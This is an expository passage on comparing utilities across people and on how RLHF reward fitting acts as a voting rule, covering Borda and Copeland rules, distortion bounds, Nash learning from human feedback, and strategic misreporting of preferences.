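Since the 1930s most economists have agreed with Lionel Robbins that no one can see into another person's mind. On this view, as *Welfare Economics* recounts, comparing people's utilities is impossible, or at least unscientific. Robbins still thought such comparisons had a place in economic advice, as value judgements. A robot that refused to make them could rule out z and w, since x is at least as good for both Ana and Ben and better for one of them, but it could not choose between x and y. The Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony speech* for Amartya Sen, the 1998 economics laureate, makes the wider point that economists who avoid such comparisons cannot reach any interesting conclusions about inequality.

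Harsanyi thought that Robbins and his followers had greatly exaggerated the difficulty. In the dictionary entry *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2008), he supposes that he has a ticket to a Mozart concert he can't attend and wants to give it to the friend who would enjoy it most. People make such judgements all the time by imagining themselves in the other person's position with the other person's tastes. To judge what the concert is worth to Ben, Ana should ask how much someone with Ben's temperament, education and experience would enjoy it, not how much she would.

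Harsanyi writes this as a function $V(A_i, R_i)$, where $A_i$ is what person $i$ has and $R_i$ lists the personal characteristics that explain $i$'s tastes. Because $R_i$ covers everything that makes people differ, $V$ is the same for everyone. We know little about its form and will make mistakes, especially about people from very different backgrounds. But Harsanyi argues that a judgement can be mistaken without being meaningless. He admits that if a group claims to love a kind of abstract art he doesn't enjoy, he may have no way to tell whether they enjoy it or are deceiving themselves.

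Comparing gains is difficult for a machine because $V$ has to explain more than choices. A psychological theory that predicted every choice Ana and Ben ever made would predict the same choices if we multiplied Ben's numbers by ten. Harsanyi can fix the units only because he assumes that how much satisfaction people get from things is a fact beyond what they choose. If he is right, a machine could estimate satisfaction from what people say and how they look, as friends do. Someone who thinks a preference is only a disposition to choose would deny that there is any such fact to estimate.

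Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, observed that economists had considered only two cases, in which utilities are either fully comparable or not comparable at all, and worked out the cases in between. We can allow a range of exchange rates between two people's units of utility, and accept a conclusion if it holds for every rate in the range. Sen's example is Nero, who by legend enjoyed himself while Rome burned. Suppose the fire raised Nero's utility by 1 unit on his scale and lowered that of each of 500,000 Romans by 1 unit on theirs. The fire increased total utility only if one of Nero's units was worth more than 500,000 of an ordinary Roman's, and we can reject that without knowing the true rate.

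This approach works well when the stakes are much larger for one person than for another. The robot in the previous section could be wrong by a factor of ten about the famine clinic and still be right to go. The approach doesn't help with Ana and Ben. Ana loses 1 and Ben gains 0.95 in moving from x to y, so y is better if one of Ben's units is worth more than about 1.05 of Ana's. Any reasonable range of rates will include values above and below that, so the robot has to decide some other way.

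In 1974 Robert Nozick raised an objection to maximising total utility that applies even if one person's gain can be compared with another's. He imagined a "utility monster" that gains far more from anything it receives than other people lose by giving it up. A machine that maximised total utility would give everything to the monster.

No utility monster exists, but a machine could wrongly infer one from behaviour. If it sets $\beta$ to 1 for everyone, it infers a utility gap of 4.6 between two options when a person picks the same one 99% of the time, and a gap of 9.2 when they pick it 99.99% of the time. The estimate grows without limit as the person becomes more consistent, so an unusually careful chooser can look like a utility monster. Capping everyone's utilities prevents this, but it also disregards part of a real gain if someone does feel that much more than others.

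### Putting everyone on the same scale

A designer can also adopt a rule that rescales everyone's utilities in the same way. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* distinguishes three reasons for doing so. The designer may believe that the rescaled numbers are accurate, that they are fair even if some people have stronger preferences, or that there is no fact about how one person's utility compares with another's and people still need a workable way to agree. Evidence that Ben feels things more intensely than Ana would count against the first reason but not the second.

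The oldest rule gives everyone's worst option 0 and best option 1. Ana's and Ben's original numbers already have this form, so x wins by 1.05 to 1.00 under this rule. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (Aziz, 2019) collects the arguments for normalising. Normalising removes the arbitrary unit, gives each person an equal say, rather like one vote each, and stops people from gaining influence by inflating all their numbers. It also makes the moral assumption that getting one's favourite option rather than one's least favourite matters equally for everyone, which is hard to accept if Ana is choosing an ice cream and Ben needs insulin.

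Sen objected that other scales are just as symmetrical. One could set each person's worst option at 0 and make that person's utilities add up to 1. Ana's value for x would then be 0.5 and Ben's value for y about 0.95, and y would win easily.

Another rule equalises the variance, which is the average squared distance of a person's utilities from their mean. The standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is 0.5 for Ana's utilities and about 0.43 for Ben's. Dividing each person's utilities by their standard deviation gives Ana 2 for x and 0 for y, and Ben about 0.12 for x and 2.35 for y. The totals are about 2.12 for x and 2.35 for y, so y wins. Ana's utilities are widely spread because she likes half of the options and not the other half. Ben's are less spread because he cares about almost nothing except y, so equalising the variance gives his one strong preference more weight.

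*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* argues for giving everyone's utilities equal variance, starting from the premise that someone who values all options equally has no influence on the result. It treats each person's utilities as a point in a space with one axis for each option. People who value all options equally lie on a line through this space, and a person's distance from that line measures their influence. Ordinary straight-line distance is proportional to the standard deviation of the person's utilities, so equal influence means equal variance. If distance is instead the largest difference on any single axis, the same argument leads to equal ranges.

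Another argument, from voting, is based on how much each person can expect to gain, by their own standards, from a tiny increase in their weight. Under certain assumptions about how ignorant we are of everyone else's preferences, these gains are equal only if the variances are equal. This is a reasonable definition of equal influence, but it isn't evidence of equal need. It rests on the moral assumption that everyone's preferences over the whole list should have the same total force, so someone with barely any preference gets as much say as someone in desperate need.

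Both rules also depend on which options are listed. Suppose someone adds an option v, worth −1 to Ana and 0 to Ben, which neither would choose, or the robot lists y twice by accident. The table gives the total for x and then for y.

| Rule | Original list | With v added | With y listed twice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal range | 1.05, 1.00 | 1.05, 1.50 | 1.05, 1.00 |
| Equal variance | 2.12, 2.35 | 1.46, 2.53 | 2.14, 2.07 |

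When everyone's scale has the same range, adding v makes y win. Ana hates v, so her scale must extend down to it, which halves the gap between x and y on her scale. When everyone's scale has the same variance, listing the winning option twice makes it lose. Whoever draws up the list of options can therefore change the result without adding anything that anyone wants.

Applying either rule afresh to each decision also leads to cycles. When there are only two options, the gap between them is the same size for everyone who has a preference, so the sum becomes a majority vote. Suppose that, of ten people, four rank C above B above A, three rank A above C above B, and three rank B above A above C. Seven prefer B to A, seven prefer C to B, and six prefer A to C, so a robot offered the options in pairs would switch from A to B, then to C, then back to A.

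The remedy is to fix each person's scale once, using all the decisions the machine might face. Insulin can then count for far more than a concert on Ben's scale. But someone has to estimate how likely each future decision is, and the result depends on those estimates.

In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth suggested a different approach, which uses the smallest difference a person can notice as a common unit. Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, argue that choices alone are enough to measure this unit, because people cannot tell very similar options apart. Suppose Ana notices a difference of 0.1 on her original scale and Ben a difference of 0.05 on his. Ana then has 10 noticeable steps between her worst and best options and Ben has 20, so x scores 10 + 1 = 11 and y scores 20. Adding v or repeating y changes neither score as long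 as it doesn't affect what they notice.

Counting utility in Edgeworth's unit, the smallest noticeable improvement, makes the moral assumption that this improvement is worth the same to everyone. A trained wine taster who can tell dozens of reds apart would then outweigh a friend who can't but enjoys them just as much. The assumption is more common than it appears, because researchers also make it when they fit separate utilities to different people with one shared $\beta$. In the noisy choice model, if "noticeable" means that the person picks the better option 75% of the time, the smallest noticeable difference in utility is about $1.1/\beta$. Counting utility in these steps is therefore equivalent, apart from a constant factor, to setting everyone's $\beta$ to 1.

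Money is the most familiar unit for comparing gains. Economists sometimes treat a price as a utility, as Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) mention in *Intuitions of Compromise*. Suppose Ana has £2,000 to spare and would pay £20 to have x rather than y, while Ben has £20,000 to spare and would pay £200 to have y rather than x. Each would give up 1% of their spare money, but the robot compares the amounts in pounds and chooses y. If Ana and Ben swapped their spare money and each still offered 1%, the robot would choose x, although neither person's tastes had changed.

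Willingness to pay is easy to observe and doesn't depend on options that neither person would choose. However, adding up pounds assumes that a pound is worth the same to rich and poor people. A designer can correct for this by giving Ana's pounds more weight, but choosing how much more requires the same comparison between people that using money was supposed to avoid.

### Rules other than the sum

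Maximising the utility of whoever is worst off also requires comparisons between people. Adding 1 to each of Ana's original numbers changes none of her choices, and the sum still ranks the four options as before. But the lower of the two utilities stays at 0.05 for x and rises from 0 to 1 for y, so a robot that maximises it switches from x to y. As Harsanyi explains, the sum requires comparing people's gains and losses, while this rule, called maximin, requires comparing their levels of utility to determine who is worse off.

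Prioritarian rules need both kinds of comparison, because they give more weight to gains for people who have less. If the robot adds the square roots of the original utilities, x scores higher than y, 1.22 to 1.00. If it first adds 1 to each of Ana's utilities, y scores higher, 2.00 to 1.64.

One option is to compare something other than utility. John Rawls, the philosopher most associated with maximin, came to define the worst off as those with the fewest "primary goods", such as income and opportunities. A machine can observe these more easily than utility. But if Ben needs insulin and Ana doesn't, the same income leaves him with less to live on.

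The Nash product removes the arbitrary unit by multiplying people's gains over some fallback instead of adding their utilities. If w is the fallback, x scores 1 × 0.05 = 0.05 and y scores 0 × 1 = 0. Multiplying Ben's numbers by ten raises x's score to 0.5 and leaves y's at 0, so x still ranks higher.

The rule also appeals to people. Moore and colleagues asked online participants to choose the best compromise between three groups of equal size. In one scenario, one proposal would cut the cost of a medical visit by $1 for one group and $101 for each of the others, and another would cut it by $51 for everyone. The first has the larger sum and the second the larger product. When the sum and the product favoured different proposals, participants strongly preferred the one with the larger product. However, they were comparing dollars with dollars, or days with days, so the experiment measured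 how people want to share gains that are already comparable.

The product also depends on the fallback. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) describes a trade-off in which the sum depends on the units but not on where each person's zero lies, while the product depends on the zeros but not on the units. Suppose that without an agreement Ana would end up at −0.1, slightly worse off than under y, while Ben would still be at 0. Her gain is now 1.1 from x and 0.1 from y. The products are 1.1 × 0.05 = 0.055 for x and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 for y, so y wins. Ana loses her preferred Saturday because she would be worse off without a deal. Bargaining may work that way, but this is a poor reason for a robot to favour Ben.

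## What happens when many people's comparisons are fitted with one reward?

Developers who use RLHF seldom explicitly choose a rule for combining preferences, such as a sum or a product. But when annotators disagree, a single fitted reward favours some of them over others, so the fitting procedure acts as a voting rule even if nobody intended it to. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys the research on which voting rule it is. This research draws on social choice theory, the mathematical study of how a group can turn its members' preferences into one decision.

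It is hard to tell how much of annotators' disagreement comes from different tastes and how much from mistakes. The 73% agreement among InstructGPT's contractors would be expected if they all had the same taste and each picked the better response 84% of the time, since two of them would then agree in 0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 73% of cases. It would also be expected if nobody made mistakes and, for every pair of responses, 84% of people preferred one and 16% the other. Averaging away the 16% corrects errors in the first case but overrules a minority in the second. Halpern and colleagues note that RLHF has worked well on tasks where evaluators largely agree, and that people from different backgrounds and cultures often have different ideas of correct behaviour.

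### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that when there are at least three options, no rule for combining people's rankings can meet all of these requirements:

- It turns every possible combination of individual rankings into a complete and transitive group ranking.
- If everyone ranks one option above another, so does the group (the Pareto principle).
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how each person ranks those two. Arrow called this independence of irrelevant alternatives.
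- No single person's preferences always decide the result.

Majority voting on pairs can fail to give a transitive ranking even when each person's own ranking is transitive. Suppose a third of people rank three responses A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds of people then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. This is called a Condorcet cycle, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described it in the eighteenth century.

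Adding up utilities avoids the impossibility by giving up independence as Arrow stated it. If Ana's preference for A over B grows stronger, the higher total can switch from B to A although nobody's ranking has changed. The comparison between A and B still doesn't depend on C, so adding utilities keeps much of what makes the requirement attractive. But Sen proved that knowing how strongly each person feels on their own scale doesn't remove the impossibility unless those scales can also be compared between people.

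A reward function gives every response a number, and numbers can always be ranked, so no reward function can represent a cycle. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) work through a case with these same majorities in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*. In the Bradley–Terry model, a two-thirds majority corresponds to a gap of ln 2, or about 0.69, between two scores. A would have to score 0.69 more than B, B 0.69 more than C, and C 0.69 more than A, which is impossible. The best fit gives all three the same score and predicts an even split on every pair.

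Reward models usually score a response from numerical features that a language model computes. If those features don't distinguish A from C, the cycle disappears from the data, but the reward model can't give A and C different scores. More features let the model distinguish more responses, but they also reveal more disagreements that a single score can't represent. In tests on preferences among jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, Dong and colleagues often found that an intermediate number of features fit best.

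### The Borda rule inside RLHF

Jean-Charles de Borda proposed judging each candidate in an election by how well they do on average against all the others. A response's Borda score is the chance that a randomly drawn person prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. A Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by their Borda scores if there are unlimited comparisons and the reward model can give each response any reward.

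The proof that Halpern and colleagues give is short. Take one prompt, and let $p(y,z)$ be the share of people who prefer response $y$ to response $z$. Training adjusts the scores until no small change to any of them improves the fit. For the score of $y$, calculus turns this into the condition

$$\operatorname{average}_z\; \sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big) \;=\; \operatorname{average}_z\; p(y,z),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $z$ ranges over all the responses, including $y$ itself, which counts as a tie. The right-hand side is the Borda score of $y$. The left-hand side is the win rate that the model predicts for $y$, and it rises with $r(y)$ along a curve that is the same for every response. A response with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher reward. Ernst Zermelo already had this equation in 1929.

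Suppose 60% of people rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats B by 60 to 40 and beats C by the same margin, so A is the Condorcet winner, the option that a majority prefers to each of the others. Its Borda score against the other two is 0.6. B gets 0.4 against A and 1 against C, an average of 0.7, so B comes first. The fitted scores are 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C, and they give these predictions:

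| Comparison | Actual share | Share the fit predicts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

Everyone prefers B to C, which raises B's score above A's, so the model wrongly predicts that most people prefer B to A. Without C in the data, A would score higher than B. C therefore changes the order of the other two even though nobody ranks it first, and Arrow's independence requirement rules this out.

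B may still be the better choice. Nobody ranks it last, while 40% of people rank A last. If everyone's scale runs from 0 for their worst response to 1 for their best, A has an average utility of 0.6. B's average is 0.4, from the people who like it best, plus 0.6 times the average utility the other 60% give it, so B scores higher than A if that majority, on average, places it more than a third of the way up from C to A. Borda's rule tends to favour responses that most people find acceptable over responses that divide them, and its critics complain that this rewards blandness.

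The finding entered the RLHF literature through Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues, who studied "hidden context", which is anything that affects an annotator's choice but isn't available to the reward model, such as who the annotator is or which standard they are applying. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) recounts that Siththaranjan's group showed that standard preference learning combines hidden contexts by a Borda-like rule. The group trained reward models on chatbot comparisons in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. These models gave each response a distribution of possible scores instead of a single number, which helped to detect the hidden context. Taking the spread of scores into account also made chatbots less vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round their safeguards.

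How developers prepare the labels can change the voting rule. Many ask several annotators about each pair and keep only the majority's answer, so a 51% majority counts as much as a unanimous one. Halpern and colleagues point out that this produces Copeland's rule, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. In the example, A wins two contests, B wins one and C none, so A now comes first.

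An and colleagues propose choosing the voting rule deliberately. They designed training objectives that approximate either Copeland's rule or Kemeny's rule, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest comparisons. So far they have tested these objectives only on synthetic data.

Other developers ask only one person about each pair. Dong and colleagues report a 2025 result by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF does pick the Condorcet winner under this assumption. But the "majority" on each pair is then one person's answer. In the example, the two annotators who judge A's contests both prefer A with a probability of only 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The result therefore guarantees agreement with the recorded labels, which may not match what most people want. A reward model that generalises across similar prompts and responses also pools labels from different people, which probably brings back some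 of the Borda averaging.

### Near-copies and unanimous preferences

A response's Borda score depends on which alternatives it is compared with. In the example, B beats A only if C makes up more than a fifth of the responses in the pool. Suppose the language model that generates the pool writes four paraphrases of A, one B and one C, and people are indifferent between the paraphrases. C's share falls from a third to a sixth, so A wins. A would also win if the four paraphrases were of B instead, so adding copies of B can make B lose.

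Voting theorists call such near-copies clones. They are rare in elections, but language models often produce them by rewording an answer or reordering its points. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Ariel Procaccia and co-authors, which weights each response by how much of the space of possible responses lies closer to it than to any other. Clones then share the weight that one response would have had. But the way closeness is defined determines how much weight C gets, and therefore whether A or B wins.

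The Borda result assumes that the reward model can give each response any score. Real reward models must also score new responses, so they compute every score from the same set of parameters. Luise Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that this restriction can make a fitted reward reverse a preference that everybody shares. Hollender and Kraiczy explain how in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026).

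In a version of their example, each response has two features, length and number of examples, both measured relative to a short baseline answer. The reward model can only compute a weighted sum of these features. Sixty percent of the annotators like length and examples equally, and 40% care only about brevity. Three responses have the values (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). The larger group ranks them in that order, and the smaller group ranks them in reverse. The best fit puts a positive weight on length and none on examples.

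Suppose each response also has a near-copy. The near-copy of the shortest response is very slightly shorter and has slightly more examples, and the increase in examples is larger than the cut in length. Both groups prefer it to the original, but the fitted reward depends almost entirely on length, so it scores the near-copy lower. This unanimous comparison has almost no effect on the fit because any reasonable weights give two near-copies almost the same score. The fit depends mainly on comparisons between responses that differ a lot, and people disagree about those.

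More flexible reward models don't necessarily solve this. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the same failure can occur when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a small neural network with one hidden layer and limits on its parameters. They also show that, under suitable assumptions, a linear reward respects unanimous preferences if the differences between the compared options' features all have the same length and are spread evenly across all directions. Developers could move their data closer to this ideal by choosing which pairs to compare.

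Hollender and Kraiczy argue that this failure matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles than when they are hundreds of annotators, who will seldom all agree. Some developers judge each pair of responses for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and one response can easily be better on all three. A reward model trained on those judgements could still give it the lower score.

### Why comparisons hide the total

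Suppose a new style of answer raises utility by 1 for 70% of a chatbot's users and lowers it by 3 for the other 30%. The average change is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, so the old style is better on average. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a user who gains picks the new style 73% of the time, and a user who loses picks it 5% of the time. Overall, the new style wins 52.6% of comparisons.

In a different population, every user gains 0.10 from the new style and so picks it 52.6% of the time. The pooled data look the same, but here the new style is better on average. No method that uses only the overall win rate can distinguish these two populations.

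The two-group example comes from *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025), which also considers larger losses for the minority. A user who loses 3 already rejects the new style 95% of the time, so increasing that loss to 30 can lower the overall win rate by barely more than one percentage point. The pooled fit therefore still gives the new style the higher reward, however large the minority's loss.

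Aouad and colleagues also calculate how much each user influences the pooled fit. If the differences between the responses follow a normal distribution, the fit recovers a weighted average of users' preferences. Each user's weight is the average of $p(1-p)$ over the comparisons, where $p$ is the user's chance of choosing one response over the other. Someone who is always undecided has a weight of 0.25, while someone who is 99% sure every time has a weight of about 0.01, or a twenty-fifth as much. An unusually consistent chooser can look like a utility monster when a machine fits a separate utility function to each person, but has very little influence on a pooled fit.

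Disagreement is symmetric when, for every user whose utility is some amount above the average, another's is equally far below it. Aouad and colleagues prove that, under this condition, a majority prefers whichever response has the higher average utility. Their "sign estimator" therefore searches for the reward function that predicts the most comparisons correctly, without fitting the size of each majority.

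In a test that did not require symmetry, on simulated users modelled on real people, standard RLHF ordered 12% of pairs differently from the users' true average utilities, and the sign estimator 8%. The improvement is worthwhile, but the simulated users were language models, which may disagree in simpler ways than people do. Symmetry also fails in the cases that matter most for a minority. If 70% of users gain 1 from the new style and 30% lose 3, most comparisons still favour it, so the sign estimator makes the same mistake as RLHF.

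### How much welfare can be lost

If the best response can't be identified from comparisons, it helps to know how bad the chosen one could be. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 1 means the method always achieves the highest possible average utility, and a distortion of 2 means that for some population it achieves only half of it.

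Gölz and colleagues calculated bounds on distortion under the earlier assumptions that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and every user has the same reliability $\beta$. If each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about $\beta/2$ when $\beta$ is large. RLHF without a penalty for straying from the original model, which amounts to Borda's rule, has a distortion of at least about $\beta$ and at most a constant times $\beta^2$. The same analysis applies to leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which rank language models by fitting one Bradley–Terry model to many users' votes.

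Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative to RLHF, achieves the optimal $\beta/2$. It replaces the reward function with a game in which two players each submit a response, or a lottery over responses, and each tries to submit the one that more people prefer. The solution is a lottery that no opponent can beat on average. Voting theorists call this a maximal lottery, and it always exists. When there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always selects it, so in the 60–40 example Nash learning gives A, whereas RLHF gives B.

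In the cycle with three equal groups, each response loses to one of the others two thirds of the time, and the maximal lottery gives each a probability of one third. The probabilities differ when the majorities are unequal, as they are for the ten people in the previous section whose majorities formed a cycle. There the maximal lottery gives A and C 40% each and B 20%, while Borda's rule always picks C.

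Exact copies of a response don't affect a maximal lottery, though Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can. In practice, developers approximate the lottery by training a language model against earlier versions of itself. When opinion is split, people who ask such a model the same question may get different answers by chance.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give a short proof of the guarantee. If a person values one response at $u$ and another at $v$, the chance that they choose the first minus the chance that they choose the second is $f(u-v)$, where $f(d) = 2\sigma(\beta d)-1$. As $d$ goes from 0 to 1 this curve rises steeply and then flattens. Call its slope at zero $k$, which is $\beta/2$, and its average slope between 0 and 1 $m$. For any $u$ and $v$ between 0 and 1,

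$$f(u-v) \le k\,u - m\,v.$$

Let $u$ be the value of a response from Nash learning and $v$ the value of a response from the best possible lottery. On average the best lottery doesn't beat Nash learning, so the average of the left-hand side is at least zero. Averaging the right-hand side gives $0 \le k\,W_{\text{Nash}} - m\,W_{\text{best}}$, where each $W$ is an average utility. Therefore

$$\frac{W_{\text{best}}}{W_{\text{Nash}}} \le \frac{k}{m} = \frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}.$$

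This is 1.08 when $\beta$ is 1, about 2.5 when it is 5 and about 5 when it is 10. The possible loss grows as people choose more reliably. When $\beta$ is small, the chance of choosing a response rises almost in proportion to how much better it is, so win rates come close to measuring average gains. When $\beta$ is 10, a person who gains 0.5 already makes the better choice 99% of the time, and one who gains 1 can hardly do so more often, so the choices show which response people prefer but not how strongly they prefer it.

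If people make no errors, the formula sets no limit on distortion. Even under the best randomised rules, distortion can then grow with the square root of the number of options, and a language model has a practically unlimited number of possible responses. Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice*, assume that people rank options truthfully and that each person's utility is a weighted sum of $d$ features, with restrictions on the size of the numbers. They show that the best achievable distortion then grows with $\sqrt{d}$, however many responses there are, so adding near-copies of a response doesn't make the guarantee worse.

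These are worst cases over all populations, so Nash learning can still do worse for a particular one. In the 60–40 example, suppose again that everyone's scale runs from 0 to 1 and that nobody makes mistakes. If the majority likes B almost as much as A, Nash learning's choice of A yields 0.6 when nearly 1 was available. If the majority likes B hardly more than C, RLHF's choice of B yields about 0.4 when 0.6 was available. The best available option is therefore at most 1.67 times as good as Nash learning's choice and at most 1.5 times as good as RLHF's, which makes Borda's rule slightly safer here.

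Actual losses may also be much smaller than the bounds. Brodkey and colleagues took people's ratings of four coffees and simulated one comparison from each person. The group of drinkers that fared worst under Nash learning would, on average, have had 1.28 times as much welfare under the lottery that suited it best. Letting the choice depend on a person's group reduced that ratio to 1.08.

### Is RLHF a decent utilitarian?

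The gap between RLHF and Nash learning can be much wider than in the comparison so far, which left out the limit on how far the language model may stray from the original, or reference, model. Gölz and colleagues proved that with such a limit the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with $\beta$, and can even be unbounded at a fixed $\beta$ if the two responses in each comparison are not drawn independently. Nash learning keeps its guarantee of about $\beta/2$ in all these cases.

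Oko, Ulichney and colleagues are much more favourable to RLHF in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, whose subtitle calls it "a decent utilitarian aligner". They study a version of RLHF that caps extreme rewards, and they trace the exponential loss to a mismatch between the responses annotators compare and those the reference model would write. If the two distributions are the same, the distortion of RLHF is at most a constant times $\beta$, which is the best any method can do, apart from the constant. If they differ, the distortion grows roughly as $\beta B$ in a representative case, where $B$ bounds the logarithm of the ratio between a response's frequency in the data and its frequency in the reference model's output. The logarithm keeps the damage moderate, since a tenfold mismatch gives a $B$ of about 2.3 and a thousandfold mismatch gives about 6.9.

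The two papers are compatible because Gölz and colleagues allow any mismatch, while Oko and colleagues measure how much harm it does. In the 60–40 example, B gets the higher reward if C makes up a third of the comparison data. But if the reference model would write C only 1% of the time, B gets that reward for beating a response that users would almost never see, and comparisons drawn from the model's own output would put A first.

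Whether the more favourable result applies depends on where a developer's comparisons come from. InstructGPT's annotators ranked responses that the model itself had written, so the match was probably fairly close. A developer who reuses a public dataset of other models' responses has less reason to expect a close match. The lay summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* concludes that diverse preferences alone don't usually make RLHF break down. That is fair if it means RLHF does close to the best that any method could with this kind of data. When $\beta$ is 5, even the best method can lose more than half of the achievable welfare.

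### Asking for more

The two populations with the same 52.6% win rate are easy to tell apart if each user answers twice. Where everyone gains 0.10, users are nearly indifferent and give the same answer both times in about 50% of cases. Where 70% gain 1 and 30% lose 3, users repeat their answer in about 70% of cases. These percentages assume that a user's second answer is independent of the first, which is unlikely if the user remembers the question, so it would be better to ask about a different but related pair the second time.

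Halpern and colleagues report proofs that two comparisons per person can be enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences in a population, if utilities depend on features in a suitably simple way. A developer could then maximise the sum of utilities or any other measure of welfare. Knowing the distribution matters even more for fairer measures, such as the product of utilities, than for the sum. Suppose one response is worth 2 to everyone, and another is worth 3 to half of the people and 1 to the rest. Their sums are equal, but the first has the higher product. With one comparison per person, each response wins half the time, as it would if everybody were indifferent.

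Gölz and colleagues show that the limit of about $\beta/2$ still applies to RLHF and Nash learning when each user makes several comparisons, because both methods pool the answers. To benefit from the extra answers, developers have to record which ones came from the same person and fit a model that takes this into account. Many would need to change how they store data as well as how they train.

Asking people to pick the best of three responses can also reveal the distribution of preferences under suitable assumptions. Response times may help without extra questions, since people tend to decide faster when they care more about the difference, but an annotator may also answer quickly because they are in a hurry. All of these signals still require a common scale for different people, and they are useful only if annotators answer honestly.

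## Will people reveal their preferences truthfully when the result is shared?

Three people share an office with one thermostat. The first wants 18 degrees, the second 20 and the third 25. Each enters a preferred temperature into a machine, which sets the thermostat to the mean. If they all answer honestly, the mean is 21. But the third person can get 25 by entering 37, because (18 + 20 + 37)/3 = 25. Once the others realise this, they have a reason to enter temperatures far lower than they want.

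If the machine uses the median instead, it sets the temperature to 20, and the third person gains nothing by exaggerating. Any request above 20 from the third person leaves the median where it was, and a request below 20 can only make the office colder. This works if everyone has a favourite temperature and likes other temperatures less the further they are from it in either direction. Economists call such preferences single-peaked.

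The median is slightly worse than the mean when everyone is honest. Suppose each person's discomfort is the square of the gap between the actual temperature and their favourite. Total discomfort is 26 at the honest mean and 29 at the median. But if the third person exaggerates enough to raise the mean to 25, total discomfort is 74, so a designer who expects even one person to do this should prefer the median.

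### Gibbard's theorems

Most shared decisions don't have a single scale with everyone's favourite somewhere along it. A rule is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others report. Suppose that people may rank the options in any order, that the rule picks one winner without using chance, and that at least three options can win. The philosopher Allan Gibbard in 1973 and the economist Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that such a rule is strategyproof only if one person is a dictator, whose favourite among those options always wins. The median avoids this because people with single-peaked preferences can't rank the options in every order. Nobody in the office, for example, would like both 18 and 25 better than 20.

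Charging people for their influence also avoids it. If discomfort in the office is measured in pence, the other two people would set 19 degrees without the third, and their discomfort would total 2p. At 21 degrees it totals 10p, so the third person pays the 8p difference. Asking for 37 degrees would save this person 16p of discomfort but raise the charge from 8p to 72p, so honesty is cheaper. However, this has the usual drawback of measuring welfare in money, and few people would want to pay each time they rated a chatbot's answer.

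Gibbard later extended his results to rules that use chance. If people can have any preferences over three or more options, and an option that everyone ranks first must win, the only strategyproof rule is a random dictatorship, in which the machine draws a name, with chances fixed in advance, and chooses that person's favourite. Nobody gains by lying, because a person's answer matters only when the machine draws their name. In the office, with equal chances, the average total discomfort would be 52, twice the total under the honest mean.

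Gibbard's 1973 theorem also covers decisions without ballots. Each person chooses an action, such as casting a vote or ordering lunch while a machine observes, and the actions together determine the outcome. If at least three outcomes are possible, and everyone always has an action that is best for them whatever the others do, then one person can force any outcome alone.

Suppose a canteen's machine asks Ana and two colleagues which dish they like best. Tomorrow it will cook the most popular answer for all three of them, breaking ties at random. Ana values curry at 0.5, pie at 0.4 and salad at 0.1, and she knows that one colleague will say pie and the other salad. If she says curry, there is a three-way tie and her expected value is 1/3. If she says pie, pie wins and she gets 0.4. A machine that assumed her answer was truthful would wrongly infer that she likes pie best.

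People change their behaviour when they know that an algorithm is learning from it. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised experiment in which 750 people used a music player. Those told that the algorithm mainly used "likes" and "dislikes" pressed those buttons 1.9 times as often as those told that it mainly used listening time. Nearly half said that they adapted their behaviour like this on real platforms, and some ignored things they liked so as not to get too much of them. These people were shaping their own recommendations, so they had no reason to mislead the algorithm to gain an advantage over anyone else. But the experiment shows that they think about what an algorithm will infer, which they would need to do to mislead it when others share the result.

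### Several people, one robot

In an assistance game with one person, the person and the robot have the same goal, so the person's strategic behaviour is useful for teaching the robot. Fickinger and colleagues studied a multi-principal assistance game, in which a robot serves several people. Each person has a private reward function and demonstrates a task once. The robot infers the reward functions from all the demonstrations and then acts to maximise the sum of their rewards. Each person wants to maximise only their own reward, so they may gain by demonstrating something other than what they would naturally do. A demonstration is an action in Gibbard's sense, so his theorems apply when people care much more about what the robot will do than about the demonstration itself.

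A common method for learning from demonstrations makes the robot's behaviour match the average of certain features, such as the time spent on each chore. If $\phi_i^*$ is what person $i$ wants the robot to do, described by these features, and $\phi_j$ is what each other person demonstrates, then the best demonstration for person $i$ among $N$ people is as close as possible to

$$\phi_i = N\phi_i^* - \sum_{j \neq i} \phi_j.$$

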